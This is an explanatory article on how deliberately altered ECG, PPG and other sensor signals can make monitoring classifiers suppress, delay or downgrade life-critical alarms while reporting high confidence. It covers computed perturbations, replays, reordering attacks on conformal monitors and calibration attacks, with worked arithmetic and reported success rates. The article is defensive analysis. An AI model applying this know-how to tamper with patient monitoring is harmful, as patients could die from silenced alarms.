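# Confident misclassification in medical monitoring: how an altered sensor signal can change a life-critical alarm

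## What is a life-critical alarm, and what does it mean to get one confidently wrong?

A life-critical alarm is a warning from a patient monitor or wearable device that a person may die or come to serious harm within minutes unless someone acts. The device measures the patient's condition indirectly, through a signal such as the electrical trace of the heartbeat. Increasingly, the alarm depends on a classifier, a program that assigns a stretch of that signal to a class such as "normal rhythm". If someone alters the signal, the classifier can pick the wrong class, and an alarm that should sound may stay silent.

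In an invented case, a man of 68 is recovering from heart surgery on a hospital ward, with adhesive chest sensors that send his heart signal by radio to a server. At 3:10 a.m. he goes into ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart and can leave it pumping too little blood. Someone has altered the signal on its way to the server, and the classifier's output is "normal rhythm, 99%". No alarm sounds, and the nurse at the central station, who has fifteen other patients on the screen, carries on working.

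The 99% is the classifier's confidence, the probability it reports for the class it chose. A wrong class reported with high confidence is a confident misclassification. Suppose the classifier had instead reported 55% for normal rhythm and 40% for ventricular tachycardia. That answer would still be wrong, but the system could be designed to respond to the uncertainty by raising a quiet alert or comparing the trace with the pulse at the finger. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the international standard for medical alarm systems, along with guidance on it. One part of that guidance, *A.1 General guidance*, suggests that the alarm system display a symbol when an algorithm cannot classify the data. A report of 99% never triggers that symbol, so nothing prompts anyone to check the result.

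Experiments on doctors suggest the same, though they did not involve alarms. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, clinicians agreed less with the AI and took longer over the diagnosis when they saw a low confidence score, and trusted it slightly more when the score was high. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came from a simulated system, so the drop may differ in size in practice.

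A silent monitor is arguably a harder case, because usually no one sees the result when its classifier labels a signal "normal rhythm". By contrast, physicians reviewed all 159,630 automated ECG readings in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* and changed about 30% of them.

### The signals and the emergencies

An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heartbeat using small voltages picked up by electrodes on the skin. Each contraction of the lower chambers, the ventricles, leaves a tall spike called the QRS complex. Each pairing of electrodes gives a different view of the heart, called a lead. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every signal and alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for a month. Five electrodes on each patient gave seven leads,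 and the bedside screen displayed two of them.

A clip on the finger supplies the photoplethysmogram (PPG), the pulse trace that an optical sensor records. Moon, Daino and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse Oximetry*, explain how the same clip yields oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. It shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940) through the finger. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, and blood poor in oxygen more of the red. For each colour the device separates the part of the signal that pulses with the arteries (AC) from the steady part due to skin, bone and veins (DC), and computes

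R = (AC660 / DC660) / (AC940 / DC940).

A calibration curve converts R into a percentage. Manufacturers derive the curve from healthy volunteers who breathe too little oxygen under supervision. Counting the pulses gives the pulse rate.

Monitors often measure breathing through electrodes on the chest. Air conducts electricity worse than tissue does, so the chest's electrical resistance rises and falls with each breath, as *Respiratory Monitoring in Motion* describes. The same electrodes can record the ECG, according to *Skin-Interfaced Flexible Sensors for Continuous Monitoring*, which also reports that posture and movement of the chest wall disturb the breathing reading. Wearables measure movement with an accelerometer, and *Advances in Respiratory Monitoring* describes one device that pairs an accelerometer with a breathing sensor. A fall typically appears in the accelerometer trace as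 a sudden drop and an impact, often followed by stillness. A fall alarm depends on a program telling that pattern from someone sitting down hard.

The table gives typical triggers for the main alarms. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* lists the triggers for asystole, extreme heart rates and ventricular tachycardia, which come from a public competition on false alarms, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015. The other triggers come from the San Francisco monitors.

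| Alarm | What is happening | Typical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole | The heart has stopped beating | No QRS complex for at least 4 seconds |
| Extreme bradycardia | The heart beats dangerously slowly | Below 40 beats a minute for 5 beats in a row |
| Extreme tachycardia | The heart beats dangerously fast | Above 140 beats a minute for 17 beats in a row |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A fast rhythm starts in the ventricles | 5 or more ventricular beats at over 100 a minute |
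| Ventricular fibrillation | The ventricles quiver and do not pump | Coarse waves without QRS complexes |
| Low oxygen | The blood carries too little oxygen | Saturation below a set limit, by default 90% |
| Apnoea | Breathing has stopped | No breath for a set number of seconds |

These numbers are choices that differ from one monitor to the next. The San Francisco monitors waited five to six seconds before raising an asystole alarm and required six ventricular beats for a ventricular tachycardia alarm.

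Ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia also differ in how quickly they must be treated. Ventricular fibrillation disrupts the pumping of blood within seconds, according to *Ventricular fibrillation dynamics reveal regional asymmetry in resilience to cardiac arrest*. The treatment is an electric shock, which is most likely to succeed if given as soon as possible after onset, because a prolonged episode drains the heart's energy reserves, according to *Part 9* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on adult life support. Ventricular tachycardia is more varied. Some patients notice only palpitations and others go into cardiac arrest, and doctors call an episode sustained if it lasts more than 30 seconds or compromises the circulation sooner, according to *Management and Prognosis of Sustained Ventricular Tachycardia in the Emergency Department*.

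Most episodes of ventricular tachycardia end by themselves. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for it as true, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died (three had asked not to be resuscitated). The alarm has to detect these few long episodes among many that would have done no harm.

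### From the body to the nurse

The invented patient's equipment resembles a real system. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free ... ECG monitoring system* (Thomas, Linnér and Dardashti, 2025) reports a trial of that system on 49 patients after heart surgery at a Swedish university hospital, with technical support from its developer. Three patches on the torso each record the heart's voltage and send it by radio to an access point on the wall, which passes it to a server. Software on the server reconstructs the usual ECG leads, using a one-minute calibration to determine how the patient's patch signals correspond to those leads. It then finds each QRS complex and classifies the beat, for example as normal or ventricular.

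A separate set of rules turns beats into alarms. Five ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute or more count as ventricular tachycardia, which triggers a red, high-priority alarm. The alarm appears at a central station where staff can follow up to 16 patients, and someone goes to the bed. In the older San Francisco arrangement, a monitor at each bed acquired and processed the signals, and a closed network linked it to the central stations.

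In both arrangements, the ECG signal becomes a stream of numbers soon after it leaves the skin. The San Francisco recordings held 240 ECG values a second for each lead. All later processing uses these values, so changing them affects the alarm in the same way as a change in the patient.

An alarm can depend on two kinds of threshold. One applies to a bodily measurement, such as a heart rate of 40. IEC (2020) calls this an alarm limit, the threshold a system uses to determine an alarm condition. The other applies to the classifier's output. For example, a designer might require a probability of 80% for "ventricular tachycardia" before the alarm sounds. An alarm is false if it sounds without the condition it is meant to signal, and missed if the condition is present but no alarm sounds. *A.1 General guidance* describes both as potentially hazardous, false alarms because too many of them lead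 staff to switch alarms off. False alarms are common in intensive care even when nobody has altered the signal.

### What an altered signal can do to an alarm

"False" and "missed" describe an alarm by comparing it with the patient's condition. Isolating the effect of an altered signal requires comparing the alarm with the one the true signal would have produced. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, built a set of test recordings for this comparison. They run one fixed alarm algorithm on both the clean recording and its altered copy. The alteration has suppressed an alarm if only the clean recording triggers it, and created one if only the altered copy does.

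The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the true signal contains a burst of interference that would have set off a false asystole alarm, and an alteration removes the burst. The alteration has suppressed an alarm, but the patient was never in danger. Suppression matters most when the silenced alarm was a true one, as in the invented case.

An alarm can also fail by sounding too late. Some delay is normal, because a monitor needs at least four seconds to recognise four seconds without a heartbeat, and designers sometimes add a wait to check that a condition persists. IEC defines the alarm condition delay as the time from the triggering event in the patient to the moment the system determines that an alarm condition exists. An alteration that hides the first minute of ventricular fibrillation adds a minute to this delay, so the patient is shocked later, when the shock is less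 likely to work.

An alarm may also sound at too low a priority. The IEC guidance on priority, *Subclause 6.1.2*, reserves its "immediate" category for problems likely to cause injury or death within seconds to several minutes, such as asystole, ventricular fibrillation and extreme lack of oxygen. Most other arrhythmias, and apnoea unless it is prolonged, fall into less urgent categories. The priority determines what staff hear. On the San Francisco monitors, a crisis alarm repeated a set of three beeps, an advisory alarm gave a single beep, and a message appeared on the screen without sound. Six ventricular beats in a row at 100 a minute counted as a crisis, while the hospital had set runs of three to five beats to advisory. Hiding one beat in a run of six would have lowered the alarm from crisis to advisory, and staff would have heard one beep instead of a repeating alarm. A test that records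 only whether an alarm sounded would count that case as a success.

### Telling alteration from noise, loose electrodes and poor models

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins write each recorded value as x = f(S, ε), where S is the patient's state, f represents how the sensor works and ε is its noise. A real emergency changes S, whereas a deliberate alteration replaces x and leaves S unchanged. The notation also covers ordinary monitoring problems. When noise is heavy, ε dominates the reading, and when an electrode is loose, f no longer works as it should. A poor model is a different problem, because the classifier can be wrong even when x accurately reflects S. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins point out that the scheme is an idealisation, because real sensors differ in delay and sensitivity.

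Noise can look like an emergency. In one case from San Francisco, six of a patient's seven ECG leads showed what appeared to be ventricular tachycardia. The seventh showed a normal rhythm, and the blood pressure had not changed. Drew and colleagues concluded that a right-handed patient was probably doing something like brushing teeth. The bedside screen normally displayed two leads, and the clean one was not among them. The same movement also contaminated the breathing signal, and the monitor reported 162 breaths a minute.

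Monitors often warn when a sensor is loose. The San Francisco monitors sounded a continuous foghorn tone when the ECG leads failed completely. Brief interference produced only a text message, but if it persisted, the monitor suspended all arrhythmia detection, including detection of lethal rhythms, and sounded the same tone. Other sensor problems can be harder to notice. Moon and colleagues note that when a finger clip slips or circulation is poor, the oximeter may display about 85% regardless of the true saturation, and the figure looks like any other reading.

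In the San Francisco data, an algorithm also failed on signals that nobody had disturbed. In some patients, the QRS complexes were small in several leads but large enough in others. The monitors undercounted the beats and raised false alarms for asystole and slow rhythms, even though a usable lead was available. Better use of the existing signals would help with these errors, but security measures would not.

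An attacker may look for the classifier's weak points and choose an alteration that exploits them, whereas interference from toothbrushing is unrelated to those weak points. The altered signal need not look noisy. A replay, for example, substitutes an earlier genuine recording for the current signal. It can consist entirely of real heartbeats from the same patient, so it contains nothing to trigger the alarm.

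Other signals may still show that the patient is in danger. An oxygen-sensor trace accompanied 96% of the arrhythmia alarms that Drew and colleagues reviewed, and a direct arterial pressure trace accompanied 28%. In a true ventricular tachycardia, the pressure can fall almost to zero, which would set off a separate alarm. But the man in the invented case wore only ECG patches, as do many patients outside intensive care.

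Attacks of this kind on real patients are uncommon, according to Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, and staging one on a ward would be unsafe. A ward recording of an attack would also contain only the altered signal, so researchers couldn't check what the alarm would have done with the true one. They therefore alter copies of stored recordings and keep the originals for comparison.

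## How does a classifier's output decide whether an alarm sounds?

A classifier only labels a stretch of signal. A separate rule determines whether an alarm sounds, so the same wrong label can silence an alarm under one rule and have no effect under another. Monitoring products and research systems use four main arrangements. In the table, p is the probability the classifier reports, and τ (tau) is a threshold the designer sets.

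| Arrangement | The alarm sounds if | What one confident error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct detection | p(emergency) ≥ τ | Silence an alarm or create one |
| Alarm filter | A monitor has raised an alarm, and p(true alarm) ≥ τ | Silence an alarm, or let a false one through |
| Agreement rule | Two signals both indicate the emergency | Silence an alarm, but not create one by itself |
| Risk score | The estimated risk of a future emergency ≥ τ | Silence an alarm or create one |

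### Direct detection, delays and priority

The San Francisco monitors and the Swedish patch system both use direct detection, with rules that count labelled heartbeats. Counting protects better against false alarms than against missed ones. If an alarm needs six ventricular beats in a row, one normal beat mislabelled as ventricular does not trigger it on its own, but one ventricular beat mislabelled as normal restarts the count. In a long episode, a single error of this kind delays the alarm by only a few beats, and the alarm stays silent only if the errors keep recurring.

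A persistence delay, which is a wait to check that a condition lasts, could remove many more alarms. The data that Drew and colleagues collected include one 16-bed cardiac unit that monitored the ST segment, the stretch of the ECG after each QRS complex, which can shift when the heart muscle is short of blood. The usual criterion requires the shift to last at least a minute, but 91% of the unit's 6,196 ST alarms ended sooner.

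The choice is harder for ventricular tachycardia. Only 25 of the 168 true alarms came from episodes of ten seconds or longer, so a ten-second delay would have removed the other 143 and delayed the warning in the long, dangerous episodes. The US standard for cardiac monitors then in force required the alarm to sound within ten seconds of the event's onset, according to Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*.

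Hospitals can also change the priority of many alarms. Accelerated ventricular rhythm, a run of ventricular beats at 50 to 100 a minute, needs no treatment under the guideline that Drew and colleagues cite. The manufacturer's default for it was a silent text message, but the San Francisco hospital had chosen a two-beep warning. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in a month, was false in 94.8% of cases, and never accompanied a cardiac arrest call.

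Alarms for asystole and ventricular fibrillation latch, which means they keep sounding until a clinician silences them. A later "normal rhythm" label does not cancel a latched alarm, so an alteration can prevent the alarm only if it takes effect before the alarm starts.

### Why alarm filters exist

In 31 days the San Francisco monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six kinds and found 88.8% of them false. The false alarm rate was 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, 67.0% for asystole and 86.8% for ventricular tachycardia. One patient, whose QRS complexes were small in most leads, accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, so the overall figure depends heavily on that patient's ECG.

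False alarms on this scale slow the response to real ones. Hu (2019), in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, traces many of them to monitors that analyse one signal without checking the others. A typical case is an alarm for ventricular fibrillation while the patient has a regular pulse. A filter can check the other signals, but Hu points out that the filters in the research literature do so after the monitor has sounded the alarm. To reduce noise, a filter would have to act before the alarm sounds or control which alarms reach a nurse's phone.

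A filter can't raise an alarm. Someone who wants to create a false alarm must therefore cause errors in both the monitor and the filter, whereas a single error by the filter is enough to silence a true alarm.

### The 2015 challenge and its score

Much of the work on filters goes back to the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015. Clifford and colleagues assembled 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening arrhythmias, recorded in four hospitals on monitors from three manufacturers. Competitors received 750 recordings, and the organisers kept 500 for testing. In one event, entries could use only the signal from before the alarm, while in the other they could also use up to 30 seconds from after it.

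The score penalises a silenced true alarm five times as heavily as a false alarm that gets through:

Score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP counts true alarms kept, TN false alarms silenced, FP false alarms let through and FN true alarms silenced.

The fivefold penalty for silencing a true alarm has less effect on the score when true alarms are rare. If 112 of 1,000 alarms are true, roughly the San Francisco proportion, a filter that silences all 1,000 scores 888 / (888 + 5 × 112), or 61 out of 100, while a filter that silences none scores 11. A fairly good score therefore does not show that a filter is safe unless the share of true alarms it keeps is also reported.

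The winning entries scored 81.39 with the signal from before the alarm and 85.04 with an extra 30 seconds of signal. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that winners silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones without the extra signal, and 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones with it. Waiting for the extra signal means fewer true alarms are silenced, but a patient in ventricular fibrillation would go untreated for those 30 seconds.

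A later filter in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* scored 83.08 without the extra signal and kept 95% of true alarms. The paper gives the 5% that the filter suppressed as a reason such algorithms were not ready for live monitors, since a missed alarm can be fatal.

### What a good filter does to 1,000 alarms

Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah (2020), in *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, trained one neural network on the ECG, one on the arterial pressure and one on the PPG. A final layer combines their outputs and classifies the alarm as true or false. On 220 competition recordings that contained all three signals, the system kept 93.88% of true alarms (its sensitivity) and silenced 92.05% of false ones (its specificity). With the ECG alone, it kept 73.33% of true alarms and silenced 87.74% of false ones on the same recordings.

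Applied to 1,000 alarms of which 112 are true, the combined filter's rates give the following result.

| | Before the filter | Still sound | Silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 112 | 105 | 7 |
| False alarms | 888 | 71 | 817 |
| All | 1,000 | 176 | 824 |

Staff hear 176 alarms instead of 1,000, and the share that are true rises from 11% to 60%. The filter also silences about seven true alarms, even with no attacker present. Some of these would probably be short episodes that end on their own, but the filter does not separate true alarms by how dangerous they are.

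The example combines rates from different populations, so it illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict what would happen on a ward. The share of true alarms comes from San Francisco, where the six alarm types included several that the competition left out. The filter's rates come from selected recordings with all three signals, but few patients have an arterial pressure line. These rates are also based on few true alarms. The published percentages are consistent with the filter keeping 46 of 49, so one more miss would lower the sensitivity by two percentage points.

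### VTaC and the results of 2025 and 2026

Ventricular tachycardia alarms are the hardest to filter, because interference can look almost identical to the real rhythm. *VTaC* (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger data set for this one alarm, with 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals and three monitor manufacturers. Of these alarms, 28.6% are true. Each patient record contributes at most five alarms, so one unusual ECG cannot dominate the count. Lehman and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 17,000 recordings in 2026, but the added ones have no labels.

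At least two experts labelled each of the 5,742 alarms reviewed for the VTaC data set. They disagreed at first on 21% of the alarms, and the data set leaves out 705 that remained unresolved, uncertain or unreadable. Results on VTaC therefore exclude many of the alarms that the experts found hardest to judge.

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, report the best score in the table below. During training, their network must also reconstruct the arterial pressure wave through a simple model of blood flow. Electrical interference on the ECG produces no matching pressure wave, so this task makes the network less likely to rely on it. Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, trained networks on features extracted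 from the signals. Their filter passes few false alarms, but it uses signal from after the alarm, so it could not decide at the moment the alarm is due.

| Filter | Signal used | True alarms kept | Share of passed alarms that are true | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from a 2015 winner, tested by Lehman and colleagues | Before the alarm | 94.2% | 50.2% | 67.32 |
| Best network of Lehman and colleagues | Before the alarm | 92.0% | 71.7% | 80.08 |
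| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | Before the alarm | 95.8% | 74.2% | 85.08 |
| Farayola and colleagues | Before and after | 94.0% | 95.0% | Not reported |

Since 2015, filters have improved mostly by letting fewer false alarms sound. The share of true alarms they keep has barely changed, and even the best real-time filter in the table silences about one true alarm in 24.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, address that loss by giving the filter a third option. The filter silences an alarm if p(true alarm) falls below a low threshold, keeps it if p exceeds a high one, and defers anything in between for review. They choose the low threshold so that, with 95% confidence, true alarms make up at most 5% of those silenced. On the VTaC test set, the filter silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true alarms (about two of 137).

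The 5% limit is a share of the silenced alarms, not of all true alarms. In a larger pooled test, a 5% limit silenced 105 of 4,323 true alarms, and a 10% limit silenced 690.

Deferral helps when the classifier is wrong but unsure. If an altered signal makes the filter assign a true alarm a 0.1% probability of being real, the alarm falls below the low threshold and nobody reviews it. The statistical guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that new alarms come from the same population as those used to set the threshold.

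### Agreement rules

An agreement rule needs no complicated classifier. Clifford and colleagues gave competitors a sample program that checks whether the arterial pressure trace is of good quality and, if so, calculates the heart rate from it. If there is no pressure trace, the program uses the PPG. If the heart rate contradicts the alarm, the program silences the alarm.

The program is more cautious than a strict agreement rule because it leaves the alarm sounding when the second signal is poor. This matters most in asystole. A stopped heart produces no pulse, so the quality check should rate the pulse trace as poor, and a program that required a clear second signal would not sound the alarm.

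Clifford and colleagues call the program particularly unsuitable for ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation. A patient in ventricular tachycardia can still have a pulse, so a pulse does not show that the alarm is false. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* summarises an earlier algorithm by Aboukhalil and colleagues that compared ECG alarms with arterial pressure. The algorithm silenced 59.7% of false alarms, but it also silenced 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms. It silenced no true alarms of other types.

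Requiring two signals makes a false alarm harder to create, but it lets an attacker silence a true one by altering either signal. Researchers have measured this effect on altered recordings. Filters that combine signals can also be harmed more by a corrupted signal than by a missing one. When Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues removed the PPG from their system's input, its score fell by 4.85 points. When they replaced the PPG with random noise but still marked it as available, the score fell by 6.42 points. For arterial pressure, the losses were 1.33 and 4.98 points. The comparison comes from a single run.

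### Risk scores for sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages the organs, develops over hours, so a warning system estimates the chance that it will begin soon. *SepsisLens* (Ou and Li, 2026) describes a research model that reads up to 31 variables, including vital signs and laboratory results. Every hour, the model updates its estimates of the risk of sepsis within 3, 6 and 12 hours. The main alert sounds when the six-hour risk crosses a threshold.

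Ou and Li chose the threshold on one group of patients and applied it unchanged to another. They picked the value with the best F1 score, which balances the share of alerts that are correct against the share of pre-sepsis hours that the alerts catch. Three rival models caught more cases at their own thresholds, but their false alarm rates were 1.8 to 2.1 times as high. A hospital could reasonably prefer either result, depending on how many alerts its staff can follow up.

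The model carries each measurement forward until a new one arrives, so a false heart rate may last an hour, but a false laboratory value can influence the score until someone repeats the test. Because the score combines many variables, one altered value may shift it only slightly, but that is enough to silence the warning for a patient just above the threshold.

### Falls, movement and a lost pulse

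Often no nurse checks a wearable device's alarm. *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* reports that several commercial smartwatches detect falls and alert emergency services. The Björn Steiger Foundation in Germany has warned that false calls from fall detection tie up rescuers whom others may need, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*.

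Movement also disturbs the pulse reading at the wrist, so wearables may discard much of what they record. Discarding disturbed readings reduces errors but leaves longer gaps. In *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse*, 40 people wore a smartwatch for about 42 minutes each, and only 314 of the 2,538 half-minute pulse segments were free of noise. Among these, the algorithm found 54 of the 55 irregular segments, but it gave no rhythm result for the other 88% of the recording.

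Google's loss-of-pulse feature uses movement as part of the decision itself. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe the chain:

1. The pulsing part of the green-light PPG drops suddenly, and the accelerometer shows that the wrist is still.
2. A classifier uses both signals to estimate the probability that the pulse has just stopped.
3. The watch switches on additional lights and sensors to look for a weak pulse.
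4. If it finds none, the watch vibrates and displays a message. A tap or a deliberate arm movement cancels the process.
5. A second check-in adds sound. After 35 seconds without a response, the watch tries to call emergency services and reports the location.

The watch places a call only if every step succeeds, which keeps false calls rare. In tests during everyday life, it made one unintended call in more than 21 years of combined wearing time. The same design also misses some real events. If three checks each passed 90% of real events independently, only 73% would pass all three. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 67.23%, measured on volunteers whose wrist pulse was stopped with a tourniquet. An altered accelerometer signal that showed movement could also block the call, even if the pulse reading was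 correct.

Evidence from real emergencies is scarce because nobody can predict when a healthy wearer's heart will stop. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first detailed account of a smartwatch detecting a spontaneous cardiac arrest.

### Which arrangements are in products

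Commercial bedside monitors normally use direct detection. The loss-of-pulse feature combines it with an agreement rule, since the watch needs both a missing pulse and a still wrist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the feature for sale in February 2025, as Shi (2025) announced in *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*. Google now offers it on the Pixel Watch 3 and 4 in 16 countries. Fall detection is also on sale, but that alone does not show that a regulator has reviewed it as a medical device.

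Hospitals already use risk scores for sepsis. Ou and Li cite a 2021 evaluation of one widely used model, which produced many alerts and still missed many cases. Wide use does not mean that a model has regulatory clearance. SepsisLens is a research model.

The evidence for alarm filters comes from research. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review, grouped 28 publications on reducing false arrhythmia alarms, 20 of them from the 2015 challenge. Syed and Yasaei state that their software is not connected to any clinical system. Commercial monitors may contain similar checks, but Hu describes the bedside monitor as a black box, so outsiders have little way of telling whether a manufacturer has built in a filter.

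## How can an altered signal produce a wrong answer with high confidence?

In many research systems, the classifier is a neural network that calculates probabilities from the signal values alone. It assigns a high probability to any class that scores well above the others, whether or not that class matches the patient's actual condition.

### From scores to probabilities

A neural network multiplies the signal values by weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, and combines the results over several layers. The last layer produces a score z for each class. A formula known as softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

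p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

The k probabilities add up to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the highest.

With two classes, the formula depends only on the gap s between the two scores and shortens to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88.1%, a gap of 4 gives 98.2% and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%.

Training widens the gap between scores in favour of the correct class on the training examples, so a wide gap on ordinary recordings usually comes with a correct answer. But the formula uses only the scores, so anything that widens the gap raises the confidence, whether it is a real change in the heartbeat or a shift that someone has computed.

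### How small shifts add up

A hypothetical single-layer classifier receives 2,500 ECG values, which is ten seconds of signal at 250 values a second. It multiplies each value by a weight of +0.2 or −0.2 and adds up the results. A positive total means "emergency". The true signal gives a total of +4, so the classifier reports an emergency with 98.2% confidence.

Someone now shifts every value by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the total by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, so all 2,500 together lower it by 10, to −6. The classifier now classifies the signal as "no emergency" with 99.8% confidence. If the values are in millivolts, each shift is one-fiftieth the height of a one-millivolt QRS complex.

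Random interference of the same size has much less effect because the upward and downward shifts mostly cancel. It typically moves the total by √2,500 × 0.004 = 0.2, which leaves the confidence in "emergency" at about 98%. Random interference would have to move the total twenty times as far to reverse the answer.

The next table shows what happens if the attacker shifts only some of the values.

| Values shifted in the harmful direction | Total | Classifier's answer |
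|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | Emergency, 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Tie, 50% |
| 1,250 | −1 | No emergency, 73.1% |
| 2,000 | −4 | No emergency, 98.2% |
| 2,500 | −6 | No emergency, 99.8% |

If an attack stops altering the signal as soon as the classifier's answer changes, the classifier gives the wrong answer with low confidence, and a system that responds to low confidence could still catch the error. Altering the signal further produces high confidence in the wrong answer.

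A real network has many layers, so a signal value doesn't have a single weight. But a small change to any value changes the network's scores roughly in proportion, and someone with a copy of the network can calculate by how much. According to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, linear models and other kinds of classifier share this weakness with neural networks, and networks that do well on new data can fail on slightly altered copies of data they have already seen. Early researchers attributed the weakness to a shortage of training data, which leaves most possible signals uncovered.

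Another reason is that classifiers often rely on different ECG features from those cardiologists look at, as *ECGGuard* (2026) points out in its study of watermarks. A watermark, which is a hidden mark embedded in a recording, can alter the features a classifier relies on while barely changing the trace. A close match between the original and altered traces therefore does not show that the change is harmless.

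### Why calibration on clean data does not carry over

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%, and likewise at every other level. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, describe the usual way to measure departures from this. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct, and averages the differences:

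Calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |share correctₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The result describes only the test data, so it gives no information about altered signals if the test contains none.

Checking calibration during use may not reveal the problem either. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 ordinary segments "no emergency" at 99.8% confidence and 20 of these labels are wrong, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. An attacker then adds five altered emergency segments, and the classifier wrongly labels all five "no emergency" at the same confidence. Now 25 of 10,005 labels are wrong, which lowers accuracy only to 99.75%, so calibration looks almost unchanged.

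Emde and colleagues used an attack to raise a network's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing its accuracy. They altered photographs by at most two steps on a brightness scale of 255, choosing changes that lowered the probability of the true class but kept the network's answer the same. The size of the effect may differ for ECGs.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that make a classifier overconfident, underconfident or erratic while its labels stay the same. Such an attack can silence an alarm. If the alarm requires an 80% probability of ventricular tachycardia and an attack lowers the probability from 95% to 60%, the alarm would not sound, even though the classifier's answer is still "ventricular tachycardia".

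Recalibration does not solve the problem. A common method divides all scores by a constant, which the designer chooses using clean data. In the worked example, dividing by 2 changes the true signal's score from +4 to +2, which gives 88.1% confidence in "emergency", and the altered signal's score from −6 to −3, which gives 95.3% confidence in "no emergency". Both confidence levels are lower than before, but the wrong answer still has the higher one. Obadinma and colleagues tested a wide range of recalibration methods and defences and found that significant limitations remained.

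### Replays and unfamiliar signals

Replaying an old recording does not depend on the classifier's weights, unlike the computed perturbation in the worked example. If the recording shows a normal rhythm from the previous evening, "normal rhythm, 99%" correctly describes the signal the classifier receives, but that signal does not show the patient's current rhythm. A perfect classifier would give the same answer, so improving the classifier cannot prevent this error.

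Ugwuabonyi and Perkins replayed only two seconds of PPG and suppressed 38% of the alarms that required the ECG and PPG to agree. An attacker could also substitute another person's recording. ECG traces are often distinctive enough to identify a person, so a system could detect the swap by comparing the trace with the patient's earlier recordings, but a replay of the patient's own heartbeat would probably pass that check.

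In *ConformalShift*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) found a way to mislead a monitor by changing only the order of genuine data. Their monitor lists every plausible class for each heartbeat, so a ventricular beat that the classifier labels normal can still be listed as possibly ventricular. A class is listed if its probability reaches a cut-off, which the monitor adjusts as doctors' verdicts on earlier beats arrive. The attack reordered those earlier beats so that the cut-off was higher when the monitor reached a chosen beat.

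In one case the classifier gave a ventricular beat a 9.4% probability of being ventricular. The attack raised the cut-off from 4.1% to 12.0%, so "ventricular" dropped off the list of possible labels. The attack succeeded on four of six such beats with one classifier and six of ten with another, while random reorderings succeeded 4.4% and 12.0% of the time. On a second database it succeeded on five of 15 with each classifier. These samples are small, but the results suggest that adding a measure of uncertainty to a monitor gives an attacker something new to manipulate.

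A confident error can also come from a signal unlike anything in the training data. Softmax divides 100% among the network's classes, which include "none of these" only if the designer added it. In the worked example, an amplifier fault that doubled every value would raise the total from +4 to +8 and the confidence from 98.2% to 99.97%, although the signal would contain no new evidence of an emergency.

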